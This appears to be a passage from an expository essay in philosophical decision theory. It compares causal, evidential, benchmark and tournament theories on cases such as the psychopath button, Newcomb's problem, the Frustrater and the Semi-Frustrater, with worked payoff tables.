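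### When the selves agree

Briggs does not think the impossibility result should worry us much in practice, because of the *tickle defence*. This is the argument that an act usually gives you no evidence about its hidden causes beyond what you already have from noticing your own motives. The "tickle" is the felt urge to act. The evidentialists' reply about Susan's craving in the Smoking Lesion case was an example of this argument.

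Suppose her craving has put the probability of cancer at 0.8, whether or not she smokes. With the earlier toy figures, smoking is worth 1 − 8 = −7 to both of her future selves and abstaining is worth −8, so both vote for smoking. In general, if your choice is no evidence about the state, all your future selves have the same beliefs, so V_j(A) is the same for every j and they all vote alike. Briggs argues that most real decisions are like this, and that all plausible rules agree when the voters are unanimous. The Philosopher's Annual describes the paper's closing mood as "wistfully optimistic", because a fully general decision theory may be unnecessary as well as impossible.

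The defence helps less with the cases that started the argument. If you could tell from your own urges the probability p that you are a psychopath, both selves would value pressing at 10 − 100p, and all three rules would recommend pressing whenever p was below 0.1. Egan's judgment that you should refrain depends on pressing giving you new evidence that you are a psychopath. Wedgwood expects attempts to explain the case away like this to fail, though he doesn't argue for this. People do sometimes learn about themselves from what they do, and decision theorists should still be able to advise them.

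### Deciding by tournament

*Tournament Decision Theory* accepts much of Briggs's framework but stops trying to give each option an overall score. Instead, every option plays a match against every other. A match works like a two-leg sporting fixture, with one game on each side's home ground and the two margins added together. The home ground of an option is the point of view of the self who chose it. Option X defeats option Y when

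[V_X(X) − V_X(Y)] + [V_Y(X) − V_Y(Y)] > 0

and they tie when the sum is zero.

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing wins by $1,000 whichever option we condition on. In the button case, refraining loses by 10 conditional on refraining and wins by 90 conditional on pressing, so it wins by 80 overall. With two options, the verdict always matches BT's, because the overall margin is twice the difference between the options' BT values.

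The theory also needs a way to pick winners from the match results. *Tournament Decision Theory* provisionally adopts the *top cycle*, the smallest set of options that each defeat every option outside the set. Every option in the top cycle is permissible. If one option defeats all the others, it is the only permissible one. Adding an impermissible option never changes which of the others are permissible.

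This handles near-dominance well. In the earlier Babylon case, where a tiny fraction of a point made BT require Babylon, Aleppo beats Damascus by 200 and Babylon by about 101, so you should go to Aleppo with or without the fraction.

The three boxes form a cycle in which A beats B by 1,220, B beats C by 200, and C beats A by 900. All three are therefore permissible. The same is true in the illustrative cycle, where each option wins one match and loses another by 2 points. The theory avoids Briggs's result because the matches need not produce a ranking, even though each match respects unanimity and ignores the selves who are not in it, as P and S require.

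The drawback is that adding a third option can make an impermissible option permissible. If only A and C are available, you must take C, but if B is also available, you may take A, even though C weakly dominates A. *Tournament Decision Theory* defends this kind of verdict by arguing that every option in a cycle loses to another, so none is clearly better than the rest. It also notes that the theory never requires a dominated option, and permits one only if the option that dominates it is also permissible.

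That guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In Schwarz's first twin-button case, green beats red by 20, red beats pressing neither by 85, and pressing neither beats green by 80. All three options are therefore permissible, even green, although you expect nothing from it and could have had $60 for certain by pressing neither.

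## Hare and Hedden on verdicts that depend on what you expect to do

Under CDT, whether you should press the button depends on how likely you think you are to press it. In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) call this feature *decision dependence*. A theory has it if what you ought to do sometimes depends on what you believe you will do.

The "ought" here is the subjective one, which depends on your beliefs, not on the facts. In Hare and Hedden's example, you are a hungry guest at a party where the food looks delicious. You don't know that it carries a lethal strain of botulism. Given what you believe, you subjectively ought to eat it, although the result will be disastrous.

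Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, expects this "ought" to guide people who are uncertain about the world, to set the standard for praise and blame, and to help us predict behaviour, since fully rational people do what they ought. Decision dependence makes both guidance and prediction awkward. You consult a theory because you haven't decided what to do, but its answer depends on what you expect to decide.

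### Two patterns

A decision is *self-frustrating* if expecting to do an act counts against doing it. The psychopath button is an example, since CDT favours pressing only if your credence that you will press is below 0.1. So if you know that you follow CDT, you can't confidently predict your own choice.

In a *self-reinforcing* decision, expecting to do an act counts in favour of doing it. As an illustration, suppose you must go through one of two doors, and a perfect predictor has put prizes behind them:

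| | Predictor expected the left door | Predictor expected the right door |
|---|---|---|
| Left door | 10 | 0 |
| Right door | 9 | 8 |

Let q be your credence that you will choose the left door. The CDT value of the left door is 10q, and that of the right door is 9q + 8(1 − q) = 8 + q. The left door therefore has the higher value only if q is above 8/9. According to CDT, you should go left if you are 95 per cent sure that you will go left, but right if you are only 80 per cent sure. Both doors are ratifiable, so you won't regret either choice once you have made it.

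EDT recommends the left door, which scores 10 against 8 for the right. BT recommends the right door, which scores +4 against +0.5 for the left. Neither verdict depends on q, because both theories use only the probabilities given each act.

Philosophers who favour two-boxing in Newcomb's problem disagree about choices like this one. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, finds four positions among them. Frank Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson agree with EDT, which recommends the left door. Wedgwood, Gallow and *Tournament Decision Theory* favour the right door. Jack Spencer and Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, permit either. James Joyce holds that the answer depends on how likely you thought each choice was when you began to deliberate. A theory can therefore recommend two-boxing without its verdict here depending on what you expect to do.

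### Three crates

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, lists Hare and Hedden among the philosophers who lean towards EDT. Their argument against CDT concerns three crates that a perfect predictor has filled. The amounts below are only illustrative, but they have the structure that the argument needs:

| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B | Predictor expected C |
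|---|---|---|---|
| Crate A | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Crate B | $1,001,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Crate C | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |

Suppose you are rational and follow CDT, and you know both facts about yourself. Option B is never worse than A and is better in one state, so you won't choose A, and you can be sure that the predictor did not expect A. In the two remaining states, C is never worse than B and is sometimes better, so you won't choose B either. That leaves C, which pays nothing, while people who choose A get a million dollars. Hare and Hedden conclude that CDT is false, because a rational and self-aware person would not choose C.

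One-boxers use a similar argument in Newcomb's problem, where they end up richer than two-boxers. But two-boxers can reply that they got more than they would have by one-boxing. Hare and Hedden think the crates case is different because this causal comparison doesn't favour C either. Someone who chooses C has three empty crates in front of them, so they get no more than they would have got by choosing A.

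It gives C no disadvantage either, and a causal theorist can base the defence on that. The people who became rich had a full crate in front of them, unlike the people who chose C. If you already think such differences are not evidence of who chose rationally, you have no new reason to change your mind in the case of the crates.

The elimination argument also has a weak point, because B is better than A only if the predictor might have expected A. Once you are certain that the predictor didn't expect A, you lose your reason for preferring B. By the end of the argument, you expect every crate to be empty, and CDT permits you to take any of them. Hare and Hedden therefore need the further premise that a self-aware person who is certain she will choose C will in fact choose it.

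The case is as awkward for Wedgwood as for CDT. Without his repair, BT recommends A, which is about $333,000 above its benchmark. But B dominates A, so the repair excludes A. With A excluded, B is $500 below its benchmark and C is equal to its own, so the repaired theory recommends C.

Weatherson rejects arguments from wealth altogether, because EDT sometimes does worse by the same standard. In his example, you see how a fair coin lands and then announce "Up" or "Down" to a demon, who has not seen the coin and must guess how it landed. The demon has already predicted your plan for heads and your plan for tails. If the coin lands heads, every theory recommends Up. If it lands tails, you have a self-reinforcing decision, with these average payoffs:

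| | Demon expected Up on tails | Demon expected Down on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

Under EDT, you should choose Down on tails, because 44 is more than 34. Your announcement then reveals how the coin landed, and you average 42 over the whole game. Under Gallow's theory, you should choose Up, because 34 + 40 is more than 22 + 44. You then announce Up however the coin lands, so the demon has to guess, and you average 127. Most of that average comes from a payoff of 400 when the coin lands heads and the demon guesses tails.

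Weatherson doesn't take this as evidence for Gallow's theory, because the large payoff comes after heads, when both theories recommend the same act. An evidentialist could reply that wealth is a fair test only within a single choice, where choosing Down earns more than choosing Up after tails. That restriction would save the argument about the crates, but the evidentialist would have to justify it separately.

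### Letting the belief settle

Joyce defends CDT by arguing that a choice is fully rational only if you make it with all the available information, so you shouldn't simply act on the beliefs you have when you start deliberating. In the button case, your growing inclination to press is information about whether you are a psychopath, and you lose nothing by taking it into account.

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, describes this kind of deliberation as a loop. You calculate the CDT values of your options, raise your credence that you will choose the best one, adjust your credences in the states to match, and calculate again. Suppose you start with a credence of 0.02 that you will press the button. Pressing is then worth +8, so you become more inclined to press. If your credence reaches 0.15, pressing is worth −5, and you become less inclined. If the adjustments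 are gradual, you settle at a credence of 0.1, where pressing and refraining are both worth 0.

Deliberation takes you to 0.1 wherever you start. With the two doors, where you end up depends on your initial credence in going left. If it is above 8/9, you become certain that you will go left, and if it is below 8/9, you become certain that you will go right.

With this reply, CDT no longer requires you to press the button, but it doesn't forbid pressing either, since the two acts are tied. Egan's judgment was that pressing is irrational. The reply also leaves you with a decision to make, because even when your credence that you will press has settled at 0.1, you still have to press or refrain. Solomon suggests that you might pick one of the tied acts, in which case the 0.1 has no further role. But if you pick pressing, you learn that you are a psychopath, and you no longer have the beliefs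 that made pressing acceptable.

Schwarz considers the view that in such cases CDT recommends indecision rather than an act. This fits the calculation, but the recommendation is hard to follow in practice. If you remain undecided about the button, you don't press it. Once you realise this, you should expect not to press, and then CDT favours pressing again.

Arntzenius instead proposes a *mixed decision*, in which you decide to press with a certain probability, here 0.1. He appeals to what he calls Piaf's maxim, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her own decisions. You would regret deciding to press, and you would also regret deciding to refrain. The mixed decision seems to avoid regret because it leaves you with a credence of 0.1 that you are a psychopath, and both acts are then worth 0.

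In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that Arntzenius miscalculates what a mixed decision is worth. Suppose Tom and Tim are brothers from an animal shelter, and are equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. A bet at even odds that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a bet that he is a dog. But if you must bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog, you are certain to lose. You can't value this arrangement by averaging the values of two fair bets, because which bet you end up with is evidence about whether it will win.

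The same reasoning applies to the button. If the mixed decision leads you to press, you are a psychopath, so a 0.1 probability of pressing contributes −9 to the decision's value. Refraining outright is worth 0, so you would prefer that to the mixed decision. Arntzenius's calculation would be correct if the final act gave no evidence about psychopathy, as when you toss a coin and act on the result. It fails when the act itself remains evidence. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

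Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, argues that if CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about the button too. This is a serious challenge to people who would take both boxes but refuse to press, because they disregard the evidence their choice gives them about the opaque box but rely on the evidence pressing would give them about whether they are psychopaths. Wedgwood and Gallow can answer that pressing, unlike one-boxing, is evidence about which act is better. A causal theorist who rejects this distinction can accept Ahmed's conclusion and press the button whenever CDT assigns pressing the higher expected utility.

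### The Frustrater

With the button, deliberation at least leaves the sensible act permissible. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe a case in which it does not. You may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has divided $100 between the boxes:

| | Frustrater expected A | Frustrater expected B | Frustrater expected the envelope |
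|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The boxes contain $100 between them in every state, so their CDT values add up to $100 whatever you believe. At least one box must therefore have a CDT value of at least $50, so CDT never recommends the envelope. Further deliberation makes this worse, because your credence that you will take the envelope falls to zero.

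Spencer and Wells think that a rational person must take the envelope, and EDT and BT agree. If the Frustrater is perfectly reliable, EDT values each box at $0 and the envelope at $40. For BT, the benchmark is about $46.67 in every state, so the envelope is about $6.67 below it and each box is about $46.67 below. Spencer and Wells also describe a case with the same structure but no strange predictor, in which a commuter can take a ferry or one of two highways. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but the commuter doesn't know which is which. Since commuters tend to think alike, whichever highway the commuter picks is probably the congested one.

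With Wedgwood's repair, BT may no longer give a good verdict here. If you are virtually certain that you won't take the envelope, the repair excludes it, leaving only two boxes from which you expect to get nothing. The repair thus reintroduces decision dependence, which BT had avoided, in choices among three or more acts.

Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, so they have to explain why the evidence from your choice matters here but not in Newcomb's problem. They do this with a second case, the Semi-Frustrater. You press a white or a black button, with either hand, and receive whatever is in the box of the same colour. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expected you not to choose and left the other empty. It is 90 per cent reliable about people who press with the right hand, but no better than chance about people who press with the left. You also get $5 for using your right hand.

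Whichever box holds the money, pressing a button with your right hand pays $5 more than pressing the same button with your left. But people who use their right hand expect 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15, while those who use their left expect $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that you should use your left hand, even though doing so is strictly dominated. They argue that people who use their right hand can't blame their circumstances for doing worse, as two-boxers can, because everyone in this case chooses in a room that contains $105.

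BT without the repair gives the same verdict. The benchmark is $52.50 in both states, so the left-handed acts score −2.50 and the right-handed acts −37.50. With the repair, Wedgwood has to exclude both left-handed acts before comparing the remaining acts. If Spencer and Wells are right about this case, the repair is mistaken in principle, because a rational person should sometimes choose a dominated act.

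Spencer and Wells explain the difference between these cases and Newcomb's problem in terms of guidance. CDT value can guide you only if you can know that a particular act has the highest CDT value and can still know this on the supposition that you choose it. Two-boxing meets this condition in Newcomb's problem, but no act meets it in the Frustrater or the button case. They argue that facts about CDT value have no bearing on what you should do in those two cases.

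Their rule still has decision dependence, as a case from Skyrms shows. A predictor has put money under three shells:

| | Predictor expected J | Predictor expected K | Predictor expected L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell J | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| Shell K | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Shell L | $0 | $10 | $9 |

J is the only ratifiable act, and Spencer and Wells find it absurd to require everyone to take it. Under their rule, you must take J if you are already highly confident that you will. Otherwise the rule gives no verdict, and they leave such cases to a further theory. EDT and BT both rank K and L equally, and above J, whatever you expect to do.

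### Is it only risk aversion?

Solomon argues that the Frustrater adds only a safe option to the older problem of unstable decisions, and that the envelope appeals to us because we dislike risk. He uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk. To value an act, you start with the value of its worst outcome and add each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. For a risk-averse person, the function might square the probability.

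Suppose your credence is 0.5 that the Frustrater expected you to take the envelope and 0.25 for each of the boxes. Each box is then worth $50 if you are not risk-averse. Risk aversion lowers that value to 0 + 0.75² × 50 + 0.25² × 50 = $31.25, so you should take the envelope. If you also let your beliefs settle, and the Frustrater is 90 per cent reliable, you end up about 85 per cent confident that you will take the envelope, although all three options are then tied.

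Causal theorists who think risk aversion is rational can therefore build it into CDT and take the envelope, while those who think it is irrational can dismiss the envelope's appeal as another instance of a familiar mistake. Solomon also uses risk-averse CDT to answer a later case of Spencer's, in which you can accept $35 or enter a room where you will face the Frustrater. Under ordinary CDT, you foresee that you would choose a box in that room and probably get nothing, so you accept the $35 and give up the certain $40 in the envelope. Someone who expects to take the envelope would enter the room.

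Even with risk aversion, CDT does not always recommend the envelope. If you are confident enough that you will take it, you should believe that each box contains $50, and then you should take a box. Solomon accepts this, and says that defending the envelope for every attitude to risk requires the evidential reasoning that causal theorists reject. Spencer and Wells can reply that the evidence is what makes the boxes a bad choice. Someone who takes a box should expect to find it empty, so they are not accepting a gamble that might go either way.

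Risk aversion also helps only a little with the button. Solomon uses payoffs of −1,000 and +100 and a credence of 0.05 that you are a psychopath. Squaring the probability of the good outcome changes the value of pressing from +45 to −7.25. With Wedgwood's payoffs, the same adjustment lowers the credence below which you should press from 0.1 to about 0.05. If your credence is 0.02, pressing is still worth about +6, so you should press.

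The Semi-Frustrater is harder for Solomon, because it has no safe option. Using your right hand adds $5 to both the best and the worst outcome, so risk-averse CDT recommends it however cautious you are. Solomon concedes a similar limit in a case of Ahmed's, in which you can flee from Death by going to Aleppo, going to Damascus, or tossing a coin to decide between them. Death cannot predict the coin, so tossing it gives you an even chance of survival, and Ahmed thinks you should obviously do that. Risk-averse CDT ranks the coin no higher than the two cities once your beliefs have settled, and Solomon is inclined to accept that verdict.
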